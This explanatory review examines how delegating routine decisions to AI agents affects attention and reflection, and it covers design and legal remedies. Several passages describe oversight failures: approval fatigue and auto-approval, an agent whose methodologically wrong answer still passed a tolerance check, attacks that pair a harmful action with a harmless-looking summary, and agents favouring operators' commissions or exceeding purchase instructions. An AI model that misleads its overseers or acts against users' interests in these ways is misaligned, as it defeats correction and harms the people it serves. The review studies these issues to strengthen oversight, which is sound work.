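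According to TCAP, a Texas coalition of electricity buyers, Sexton found that automatic payment increased electricity use by 4% to 6% in homes and 7.3% to 8.1% in businesses. For a household with a $150 monthly bill, a 5% increase would add $90 a year. Duke Today (2015) attributes the effect to "reduced salience", meaning that people become less aware of what electricity costs. The larger effect in businesses is striking, since they might be expected to watch costs more closely than families do.

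Automatic payment takes away a monthly occasion to be surprised by the total and do something about it, but it doesn't make anyone worse at reading a bill or turning off a heater. In the terms of the grocery example, people still had the skill to revise the habit but were less likely to notice a reason to.

The main doubt about this evidence is that customers chose whether to sign up. A family might arrange automatic payment when it moves to a bigger house or has a baby, either of which could also raise its electricity use. It is also unclear how much of the extra use was a mistake. Sexton describes it as consumption above what people would choose "with full attention to price", but some of it may have come from people who had kept their homes colder than they needed to.

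### When the card expires

A study of subscriptions avoids the problem of people choosing to sign up at a convenient time. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used records from a large American payment card network to follow about 635,000 subscriptions to ten services, including entertainment, newspapers and home security. A subscription normally renews each month unless the customer cancels. When the customer's card expires or goes missing, the subscription usually ends unless they enter the new card's details.

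On average, services lost 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month and 8% a month around the time of a card replacement. One service lost more than 30% of its original subscribers when their cards changed.

This comes close to isolating the effect of having to choose. A bank sets a card's expiry date long before its owner gets tired of a streaming service. The new card changes only what happens if the subscriber does nothing, while the service, its price and the subscriber's ability to judge it stay the same. Einav and colleagues also compared people whose cards changed 6, 12 and 18 months after they subscribed. Cancellations jumped by similar amounts whenever the card changed, so the jump can't reflect something that usually happens after, say, a year.

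People might have moved their subscriptions to another card instead of cancelling them. Einav and colleagues checked whether people used their accounts less after getting a new card. Spending on groceries and gas, which doesn't involve subscriptions, recovered fully, suggesting that most people had not switched to a different card.

To estimate how often people think about a subscription, the researchers used a simple model. Let v be what the service is worth to a subscriber in a given month, minus its price. It changes from month to month:

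vₜ = ρvₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here ρ determines how much of last month's value carries over, and ε is a random change. An attentive subscriber cancels as soon as v falls below zero. In an ordinary month, a subscriber is attentive only with probability λ, and otherwise the subscription renews. The model treats every subscriber as attentive in the month after a card replacement.

The average estimate of λ was 0.18, which corresponds to thinking about a subscription once every five or six months. At that rate, someone who permanently loses interest in a $15-a-month service would pay for an average of 4.6 further months, or about $68, and would have a 30% chance of still being subscribed after six chances to cancel. The estimates for individual services ranged from 0.04 to 0.50. At one service, people kept their subscriptions for an average of 14.2 months but would have kept them for only 3.9 if they had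 always been attentive. Across the ten services, inattention raised sellers' revenue by an average of 87%.

The data fit almost as well with another explanation, that people may know they no longer want a service but put off cancelling because it is a nuisance. If so, the nuisance raised revenue by about 120%. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more, and cite a survey in which nearly 90% of people underestimated what they spent on subscriptions. On average, respondents spent more than three times their first guess.

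The same inertia that kept people paying may also have ended their subscriptions when they didn't enter a new card number. As with the pension plans, changing the default can greatly change behavior without much reflection, so the jump in cancellations can't be treated as the number of people who reconsidered.

Even so, many of those who cancelled presumably knew what they wanted once they had a reason to think about it. Inattention is a more hopeful explanation than lost skill, which takes practice to regain, because people who haven't thought about a subscription may only need to be asked about it. This explanation also fits the repeated collective-risk game, in which people revised their agents' instructions after the experimenters stopped play.

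An AI agent could make the problem worse or better. If it updates the card number everywhere when a card is replaced, it removes one of the few events that happen to make people reconsider what they pay for. But automatic payments only repeat a choice, whereas an agent could also detect that nobody has opened the streaming service since March. The studies of bills and subscriptions therefore show the harm of losing the moment of choice when nothing replaces it.

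### Where the saved time goes

The available evidence suggests that people who delegate chores at home mostly use the time they save to relax. If they used it to think about more important things, as defenders of delegation hope, they could make up for some of delegation's effects on skill, effort and attention. In a study described by Stanford University (2026), Blank and coauthors used browsing data from more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. They estimated that generative AI made people 76% to 176% more efficient at online chores such as planning travel and shopping for detergent. At those rates, an hour's work would take 22 to 34 minutes.

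ChatGPT users spent the extra time on things like Instagram, Netflix and seeing friends. A person may work out that they want to change jobs while talking to a friend, but browsing data can't record this kind of thinking. The study is therefore only weak evidence that people didn't reflect more, though it makes it harder to assume that they did.

Delegating work to AI may not give workers any free time. Briefly's *AI eats leisure time, makes employees work more, study finds* reports on a study by Jiang and colleagues of time diaries that Americans kept between 2004 and 2023. People in occupations more exposed to generative AI worked longer hours and had less leisure. The diaries cover only about a year after ChatGPT's release, and the researchers inferred people's exposure from their occupations, so some of those working longer may not have used AI.

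Even when people save time on one part of a job, they may not be able to use it for checking. Suppose AI lets a scientist come up with hypotheses twice as fast, but testing each one still takes three months in a laboratory. The scientist may be thinking as hard as ever, and some of the extra ideas may be good, but a larger share of the hypotheses will go untested.

### A year with an agent

None of these studies followed people who handed routine decisions to an AI agent for months and then tested them without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) identifies a similar gap for general-purpose AI assistants. None of the research designs it reviews links, at any meaningful scale, individuals' use of an assistant with what those same people can later do alone. Such research is possible, since teaching platforms routinely connect students' recorded work with what they learn,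 and one has supported an estimated 147 studies.

*Verification Learning Theory* proposes a useful test of judgment, which researchers would give months after people had practiced with an AI. In one example, the only evidence that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise is a trial on trained athletes. The right response is to withhold judgment, because the trial didn't include people who rarely exercise. A similar test could show whether long-term users of shopping agents can still recognize when a product's reviews don't apply to them.

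Researchers could randomly give some households an agent to make routine decisions for a year, then take it away. They could measure skill by asking people to choose between two insurance policies, and effort by timing how long people tried before giving up. To test whether people had lost track of their aims, researchers could ask what instructions the agent had been following and whether the household would give the same ones again. They would need to ask similar questions of the households without an agent, since those households may also have gone a year without asking why they buy what they do.

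## Whether design can bring reflection back

Many people who had kept paying for a subscription cancelled it when they got a new payment card and had to decide whether to continue. Developers could deliberately build similar decision points into agents, so some researchers think delegation's effect on reflection depends largely on the agent's design.

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can continue. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, which use checklists for this purpose. As Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) recount, Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that forcing functions reduced overreliance on AI advice more than explanations did, although the most effective ones frustrated people.

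Researchers have since tested questions about an AI's plan, AI that sometimes withholds advice, advice that covers both sides, and checkpoints partway through a task. Reflective Escrow and the most detailed scheme for matching friction (a deliberate pause, question or extra step) to risk are still proposals.

### Asking for the person's view first

Mitchell and colleagues propose that users record their own view before they see an agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't become the starting point for their thinking. For example, a shopper may not notice unwanted spinach in the agent's basket unless they have already written "coffee, rice, no spinach" and can compare the two.

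Recording a view doesn't stop people from abandoning it. In the trial of 50 analysts, those who had already taken a side usually switched when the agent disagreed. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), participants answered financial questions before seeing an AI's advice. Those who didn't consider themselves experts and got advice on every question switched to the AI's choice in 73% of their final answers. The advice was always sound, so switching often made sense. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice without first recording a view, so they can't show whether recording one made people more careful.

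The main drawback is that the user does some of the work the agent was supposed to save. A household that writes a full shopping list before looking at the agent's basket could order from that list without the agent. The method suits occasional decisions better. A lighter version could ask only for the user's criteria, such as insurance under $500 that covers a bicycle.

### The best case for both sides

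*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes AI that presents competing hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation. The user has no single answer to copy and so has to weigh the evidence. In the trial of 50 analysts, such an agent would have argued for both statistical methods, not just the one chosen by coin flip.

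*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) tested a version of this with 290 people, who judged whether a theme was present. One group got the AI's recommendation, another explored the evidence without one, and three more had no AI or a recommendation with extra material. The study's title gives its main finding, and its two measures show how performance can stay the same while bias differs:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

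c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes a person spots (hits), F is the share of absent themes they wrongly report (false alarms), and Z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. The first measure, d′, shows how well someone can tell present themes from absent ones, and c shows whether they tend to say yes or no. A person with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. Someone with 90% hits and 34% false alarms has the same d′ but a c of −0.44, because they say yes more readily. If half the cases contain the theme, the first person is right 80% of the time and the second 78%, so a simple accuracy score would barely distinguish them.

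Two-sided advice can also annoy people. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 158 respondents commented on different kinds of AI advice. Six were confused or uncomfortable when the AI suggested divergent options, and one found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Among those shown only which options to avoid, 23 wanted to know what to do instead. Seven wrote that the AI had made them think harder, and five of those seven had received a single recommended treatment. These numbers are small and the comments were voluntary, but they suggest that one recommendation a doctor disagrees with may provoke more thought than a balanced list.

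*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) offers a plausible explanation of when a second option helps. Showing people two candidate answers improved their judgment when it made checking easier, for instance by pointing to one hypothesis in a long text. It didn't help when checking took more effort than forming the first answer had, or when the wrong candidate was distracting. By that reasoning, an agent might usefully compare two insurance policies that differ in one clause, but offering an alternative to each of 42 groceries would mostly give people more to skim.

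### Questions about the agent's plan

An agent can also ask its user to examine a plan before approving it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" when the stakes are high. In January 2026, Ghosh and colleagues published a controlled comparison of two such questions.

The 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews or tidying council meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered any questions their group was given, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The "Assumptions" group had to choose a step in the plan and work out what the AI had assumed. The "What if" group had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed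 or changed. A third group answered both sets of questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

The Assumptions group accepted faulty work less often than the What if group (p = 0.008) and judged the work more accurately overall (p = 0.04). But none of the three groups that answered questions differed reliably from the control group on either measure. The groups also did not differ reliably in how often they rejected sound work. People in the Assumptions group were more likely than the control group to change their rating of the work, but this difference was no longer reliable after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks.

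Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the Assumptions question was the most effective at reducing overreliance. In their results, it reduced overreliance more than the What if question did, but that doesn't establish that it works better than asking no question. Their adjusted analysis makes the comparison with the control group even harder to interpret because, as printed, it reverses the main result.

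| Group | People | Adjusted accuracy, as printed | If the analysis counted errors instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 60 | 52% | 48% |
| Assumptions | 45 | 33% | 67% |
| What if | 50 | 58% | 42% |
| Both | 59 | 42% | 58% |

The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards, as the last column assumes. That would restore the order seen in the unadjusted results and explain why people do better on tasks with planted errors in the adjusted analysis but worse in the unadjusted results. Even then, the paper gives two conflicting tests of the gap between Assumptions and no questions (p = 0.002 and p = 0.33), so it is unclear whether the questions helped at all.

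Overall workload did not differ reliably among the four groups (p = 0.39), although people found the Assumptions questions less mentally demanding than both sets of questions together. They rated both sets together as the most helpful, but the group that received both was not reliably better at catching errors than any other. In separate interviews with 12 people, one described What if as "more mental work than I expected". Another used the Assumptions question to find that the AI had relied on information it didn't have.

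The experiment may understate how much questions can help ordinary users. The control group also had to rate each draft twice and write feedback, with a possible bonus for doing it well, and few people review a shopping basket that carefully. As in Shaw and Nave's experiments, incentives may explain some of the care participants took.

### An AI that sometimes withholds advice

An AI that abstains when it is unsure leaves the decision to the person and, in principle, shows them where to be careful. In the experiments on film questions, people using AI might have said "I don't know" more often if the AI had said it first.

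The October 2026 study by Wolczynski and colleagues doesn't test this, because its AI abstained at random. The researchers studied how people respond to an adviser that is sometimes silent, whatever the reason. They analyzed data from 455 people, who each made eight financial decisions. Every question had two good answers and two or three bad ones. One group got advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, and on two of the middle four questions it displayed "No advice available." Both groups then got advice on the last two questions, always for a good option the participant had not already chosen. The researchers counted how often people switched to it.

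| Group | Measure | Always advised | Sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115) | Advice accepted | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Self-rated experts (115) | Mental burden, from 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Everyone else (340) | Advice accepted | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Everyone else (340) | Mental burden, from 1 to 5 | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The fall in acceptance among non-experts could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' responses is more reliable (p = 0.016). Among self-rated experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always advised, but rose from 61% to 67% when it sometimes abstained. Constant advice seems to have tired them, though these figures come from a small subset of answers.

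Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to the lighter mental burden, but they estimate that this explains only about 2.3 percentage points of the roughly 15-point increase. People's responses to abstention depended on whether they thought they were experts, not on how accurate they actually were.

People may accept more advice without thinking harder about it. The advice in this study was never wrong, so following it more often did no harm, and exploratory results suggest that doing so made self-rated experts' final answers more accurate. If the AI made mistakes, the same willingness to follow advice could lead people to accept more of them. The study also didn't measure whether people thought more carefully when they had to decide alone, though abstention seems most likely to help reflection in those cases. Abstention mainly disadvantages people who want help and don't get it.

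### Pauses and periodic reviews

A delay gives people time to notice a problem before the agent acts, and a periodic review makes them reconsider instructions they have stopped thinking about. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting users choose whether and when to see an AI's output, so they can try the task alone first. They also recommend enforced breaks and rotating people between assisted and unassisted work. They base these proposals on earlier research and don't test them on people overseeing agents.

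The best reasons to expect periodic reviews to work come from interruptions not designed as reviews, such as the card replacements and the break between collective-risk games. A grocery agent could create a similar interruption every three months by pointing out that the household has cooked three nights a week since spring and asking whether it still wants ingredients for five. Answering would take a minute, and the question concerns the aim behind the orders, which people don't see when they approve baskets one at a time.

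*PAUSE* (Ul Alam, 2026) presents a free online self-check of AI use. Users answer questions about the past two weeks and get a score from 0 to 100 in each of four areas, including reasoning and learning. Higher scores mean they hand over more of their thinking to AI. Ul Alam states that there is no evidence yet that the scores are reliable or valid. People who defer to AI without realizing it may also report that they don't. The tool partly addresses this with a short test in which users look for the flaw in a research claim.

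As with other prompts, people will learn to dismiss reviews that come too often or nearly always end in "no change".

### Holding an action until someone has seen the reasons

Michael Schrage, a lecturer at MIT Sloan, proposes a more elaborate pause. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy explains that his "Reflective Escrow" holds an agent's proposed decision and the reasoning behind it before the agent acts. An accompanying "Agent Charter" sets out whose interests the agent represents, what it may decide alone and what it must refer to a person.

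Schrage starts from Thomas Schelling's idea that people have competing selves. A chief financial officer preparing for an earnings call may want to challenge every assumption, but at midnight may just want to get through seventeen open decisions. An agent told to "clear the queue" serves the tired self. Reflective Escrow would show which self the agent had served, and people's reviews would help train the agent for next time.

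The Initiative itself describes this approach as theoretical. The tired officer could approve everything in escrow at midnight too, so the pause would have to last until morning, or someone else would have to do the review.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) sets out a five-part format that such a record could use: the options, the recommendation, the rationale, the agent's confidence and a "falsifier", meaning something that would show the recommendation to be wrong. An agent choosing car insurance might report that it compared two policies, recommends the one that saves $70 because both offer the same cover, and is 80% confident. The falsifier might be that someone plans to drive abroad. The paper describes using the format to delegate the initial design of a software project, which an AI finished in a few hours, but this was one author's experience and not a controlled test.

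The falsifier seems the most promising part, because the user may know about the trip when the agent doesn't. The rationale could increase misplaced trust. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's stated reasons may not be what drove its actions.

### Why asking about everything can fail

When an agent asks permission before every action, users stop reading the requests and approve a dangerous one as quickly as the rest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and Perplexity have named this approval fatigue as a core weakness.

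Some people stop approving actions individually. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents that handle files, and 80 of them involved automatic approval. Some users had turned it on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In another 31 reports, users could not judge the prompts because they showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) used simulations rather than observations of people, and found that a system that refers more actions to a tiring reviewer can be less safe than one that refers fewer.

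*Intelligent AI Delegation*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in February 2026, borrows the term "zone of indifference" for the range of requests that people carry out or accept without scrutiny. It proposes matching friction to the situation, so that agents let routine actions through but ask for a justification or manual intervention when uncertainty rises or something unexpected happens. Whether an action can be undone also matters, so drafting an email needs less checking than sending it. Very small, predictable tasks could skip the whole delegation procedure, since managing it might take more effort than the task is worth.

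The proposal would let an agent act without asking when either the stakes or the uncertainty is low. Taken literally, this would allow an agent that was sure of the account number to transfer a house deposit without asking. But elsewhere the paper requires explicit confirmation for irreversible or high-consequence actions, which is the better rule. It also recommends that agents question ambiguous requests. That could restore some of the reflection lost when an agent, unlike a human assistant, complies without comment.

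Users seem to want something similar. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) found that students gave an agent wide latitude on low-stakes work but wanted to confirm actions that were irreversible or visible to others. They regretted unauthorized action more than incorrect output. Wheeler and colleagues likewise recommend letting people choose where an agent must stop and ask.

In the closest test of selective checking, *When Should Users Check?* (Weitekamp and MacLellan, 2025), 48 people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. A model timed the requests for confirmation by comparing how long a check would take with how long it would take to find an error later, fix it and redo the work that followed. Compared with checking only at the end, this cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. The time saved doesn't show that people thought more carefully about whether the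 task was worth doing.

A simpler change is to make each review easier. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show the user everything that changed. The household could then review three new items, one missing item and a total $12 higher than last week, instead of rereading 42 items.

### Five seconds each, or a hundred seconds for five

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a week and its user will spend 500 seconds checking them. The user can look at every action for five seconds, or at only the five riskiest for 100 seconds each.

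Let q₅ be the chance of catching a mistake in five seconds, q₁₀₀ the chance of catching it in 100 seconds, and r the share of all mistakes that are among the five actions the agent selects. Checking everything catches a share q₅ of the mistakes, and checking five actions catches r × q₁₀₀. The second method is better when

r > q₅ / q₁₀₀

If a quick look catches 20% of mistakes and a long one catches 80%, r has to be above 25%. These rates are invented, but they show how much the result depends on which actions the agent chooses.

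| Share of mistakes among the five selected | Caught by checking those five | Caught by checking all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no better than picking at random) | 4% | 20% |
| 25% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 48% | 20% |
| 90% | 72% | 20% |

The selective method compares better when reviewers are fatigued. If months of routine approvals reduce the quick look's success rate to 5%, the selective method catches just as many mistakes when the agent's five selections include only 6.25% of them, which is barely better than chance.

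An agent can recognize high-stakes decisions, such as a large payment or a contract that is hard to cancel, more easily than its own mistakes, which it would have avoided if it had recognized them. Selecting high-stakes decisions for human review catches many of the most serious mistakes, even when the agent has detected no error. This method fails when the agent lacks the information that makes an action risky. For example, a $4 jar of peanut sauce looks routine if no one has told the agent about a new allergy.

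People don't fully agree about risk either. When reviewers labeled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Attackers could also exploit a system that checks only what looks dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks that pair a harmful action with a harmless-looking summary.

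As a safeguard, a household could check the four actions the agent rates riskiest and one chosen at random, which would still take 500 seconds. If 3% of actions are mistakes and the agent's selections include 60% of them, the random check would find a mistake only about once every two years. That is too rare to teach the household much, but a developer who combined results from thousands of households could learn which mistakes the agent was failing to flag.

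Developers would also need to know how well people check. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and giving those who miss them a break or more training. They also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They acknowledge that employers could misuse such monitoring to judge their staff. At home, the agent would have to remove a planted error before placing the order, even if nobody had spotted it.

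## What law and public policy can do

A company whose agent interrupts people less may win more customers, so developers have limited reason to add pauses and reviews voluntarily. Governments could require these steps. They could also leave the design of agents alone and make mistakes easier to undo, or make companies pay for mistakes. People would have to do very different things to benefit from each of these policies.

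| Policy | What people must do for it to work |
|---|---|
| Human review of decisions | Notice that a proposal is wrong while looking at it |
| Cooling-off periods, easy cancellation | Notice a bad purchase soon enough to undo it |
| Renewal reminders | Read the reminder and think about the purchase |
| Duty of loyalty on companies | Very little, if regulators or courts enforce it |
| Limits and instructions that users set | Know what they want, and update the instructions when that changes |
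| Published override rates | Very little, if regulators can interpret the figures |
| Required practice without AI | Keep a skill by using it occasionally |

### A person who reviews the decision

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it.

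Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laws rarely name a psychological bias, and this is a sensible one to name. But awareness may not help much, since training and instructions didn't prevent the bias in earlier experiments. Article 14 also sets no standard for how many mistakes overseers should catch. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, it generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person would catch 40% of false matches and their misses were independent, together they would catch 64%. The true figure is probably lower because both are checking the same match from the same system.

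No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it that July by amending the AI Act, as the law firm Cooley reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the article will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

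Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorizes or that the person has explicitly agreed to. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

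Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Under European regulators' guidance, token human review doesn't exempt a decision from this rule; the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. By that reasoning, a shopper who habitually approves every basket an AI agent fills isn't really making the decision.

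But neither law does much for that shopper. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses mostly covers systems that judge people, such as those that score credit or sort job applications. It includes an insurer's system for pricing life insurance, but not the agent that helps a customer pick a policy. The Act's duties for users of AI systems also don't apply to people using them for personal purposes. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) points out that fixed risk categories can miss harms that a consumer never sees, such as an agent preferring products that earn its operator a commission.

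Article 22 of the GDPR mainly protects people from organizations' decisions about them. It arguably also covers an agent's purchases, since a purchase creates a contract and so has a legal effect, but one of the exceptions would probably apply because the user asked for the agent's help. The user would still have the right to contest the decision, but that right is of little use for routine purchases such as groceries.

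### What reviewers found in a biology laboratory

Even where the law requires review, people may not be able to do it well. In July 2026 the research institute Data & Society published *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's study of people whose job was to check agents' work. It describes a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. Passi and Singh argue that a person can oversee an agent only if they know its limits, can see what it is doing, can control it and can step in before a failure does serious harm. Developers tend to provide ways of stepping in, such as a pause button, because these are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

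One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at nearly the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The scientists found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

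Reviewing agents' messages can take longer than the task. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents had to find the two US cities farthest apart among those where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

Watching an agent while it works is harder still, because the reviewer has to keep up. The laboratory's lead researcher looked for a few telling signs instead of reading everything. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lines showing their positions on a graph should too. But this check can't catch every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting the numbering can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the graph will still look normal.

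The scientists could also instruct the agent in advance, but they disagreed about how much to tell it. With brief instructions, the agent made its own assumptions and did slightly worse. Detailed instructions took the scientists' time, used more computing and risked revealing the solution. Households face a similar choice between telling an agent to spend less on food and listing which brands to buy.

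Passi and Singh studied a single laboratory and don't measure how often reviewers missed mistakes. Passi also co-wrote the paper by Mitchell and colleagues arguing that oversight wears people down, so the two papers are not fully independent. Still, experts who were looking for failures should do better than someone glancing at a shopping basket. Shoppers have one advantage because they usually care more about the result than the method. If an agent searches only one shop and happens to find the cheapest fridge, the household has lost nothing on that purchase.

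Passi and Singh want developers and the organizations that adopt agents to do more of the oversight. They recommend that organizations secure access to agents' records and give named people the time and authority to stop an agent. A household has no such organization to oversee its agent, so it can rely only on the company that supplies the agent and on consumer law.

### Undoing a purchase

Consumer law often assumes that people will notice a mistake after buying something. In the EU and the UK, online shoppers generally have 14 days after delivery to return goods without giving a reason. Since June 2026, EU rules have also required online sellers to provide a simple way to withdraw from a contract on the website or app where it was made. The United States has no general right of this kind for online purchases.

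A cooling-off period lets a buyer return a coffee machine that an agent picked badly. The rules exclude food that spoils quickly, such as spinach, and most flights and hotel bookings for fixed dates. The period is also less useful to buyers who don't check what the agent has bought. The law firm Linklaters warns that agents could lead to breaches of cancellation rights and of rules on what sellers must disclose. If only the customer's agent read the information, it may be unclear whether the seller has informed the customer.

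Renewal reminders are meant to make subscribers reconsider. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 provides for them, including at least one every six months for subscriptions that renew monthly, but the government postponed these rules from their planned start in spring 2026. At the average level of attention estimated in the study of replaced payment cards, someone who loses interest in a subscription pays for 4.6 unwanted months. If a reminder every six months always made them reconsider, this would fall to about 1.6 months.

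Real reminders work less well because people ignore them. They may stop working altogether if an agent handles the household's email and files them as routine. A rule could require agents to pass reminders on, or to add what they know (for example, that nobody has used the service since March).

Easy cancellation matters because people who notice an unwanted subscription will keep paying for it if they give up halfway through cancelling. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024, but a court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025. An older law still requires online sellers to offer a simple way to stop recurring charges. Agents could make cancelling easier than either rule would, if companies let them access customers' accounts.

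The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which it scheduled for proposal in the last quarter of 2026. Its 2025 consultation covered manipulative design, unfair personalization and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Parliament and the member states would have to agree on any proposal, so the act is unlikely to protect anyone soon. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers called in November for "meaningful human oversight" and stronger safeguards for uses of AI that are highly autonomous or difficult to reverse.

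### Who pays for the wrong printers

If someone tells an agent to buy one printer for up to $150 and it buys three, the seller will probably treat the order as binding. Most US states have adopted a law under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A human agent who ignored instructions might have to compensate the person they were acting for, but software has no money. The user has to return the printers or make a claim against the company that supplied the agent.

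The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, has published guidance for businesses that use AI agents. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that a company is as responsible for its AI agent as for an employee, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Most of the guidance concerns agents that deal with a company's customers, but one example covers a service whose agent searches for deals on a customer's behalf. That service should disclose how much of the market it searched and any links it has with suppliers. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a CMA research paper, suggests safeguards for personal shopping agents, including mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions and clear liability if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions.

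Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the UK on November 24, 2026. That day, the CMA (2026) insisted that suppliers let people easily control what an agent can access and how much it does alone. It said suppliers' terms should contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta had already changed its terms after talks with the regulator. The CMA also urged customers to check their agent's permissions when they sign up and regularly afterwards. This is good advice, but people tend to stop checking regularly once an agent works well.

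US regulators have said less about agents that buy things. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors, a position that would make it harder for companies to blame the software. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the FTC's 2024 cases against AI companies mostly concerned exaggerated marketing. It is unclear which practices by agents the FTC would consider unfair. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that gaps in liability remain, especially for the companies that develop the underlying models.

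Liability also affects who learns from mistakes. A household that pays for two extra printers may assume that it gave bad instructions, while a company that has to refund thousands of such orders will look for the fault. Making companies pay could therefore replace some of the information they lose when customers stop complaining, though only for mistakes that somebody notices. The CMA has also set up an online form where people can report problems with agents.

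### Loyal to whom?

Some mistakes are nearly impossible for a user to notice. An agent might choose between two insurance policies with the same cover, one for $400 and one for $430 that pays the agent's operator a $40 commission. If the agent buys the second, its user sees a reasonable policy at a reasonable price and has no reason to object, but a million such purchases would cost users an extra $30 million.

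Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that companies should have a duty of loyalty to the people who use their agents, especially in fields such as finance and health. Lawyers have this kind of duty as fiduciaries, which means they must put their clients' interests first. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that conversational AI currently has no fiduciary duty to its users. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosing commissions would help less, because disclosure works only if people have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to. Users may also never see the options that the agent passed over.

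*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) interprets a fiduciary duty to users as barring developers from sacrificing users' interests for their own, while allowing them to consider commercial factors and run a profitable business. The duty could also affect the hidden instructions that companies routinely add to users' requests. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that secret instructions that conflict with a user's request could violate the principle of loyalty.

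A US bill would write into law a duty of loyalty to the user of an AI agent. Senator Mark Warner introduced it as S. 5051 in July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and Congress has not passed it. The summary by Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), also lists an FTC registry of trusted agents and the freedom to change agents. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* reports that platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to let in outside agents, so a shopper could send their own agent to Amazon instead of using Amazon's. The freedom to switch matters for correction because someone who discovers that an agent serves them badly can do little about it if they can't leave.

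In *AI Agents Are Not Agents*, Pei (2026) is more skeptical. Pei's review of 62 academic, policy and practitioner sources found a growing expectation that the AI agent itself be loyal, as if it were separate from its provider. This can hide how much the provider still controls. It may also leave users responsible for things beyond their control, while the agent's duty has no real force. The objection applies strongly to duties placed on software, but less to the proposal by Genasci Smith and colleagues, which places the duty on companies.

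Loyalty is also hard to measure. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* tests an agent in 47 scenarios where faithfully carrying out a request can conflict with staying within what the user has permitted. Its developers warn that the pass rates describe performance in those scenarios and are not broad evidence of loyalty.

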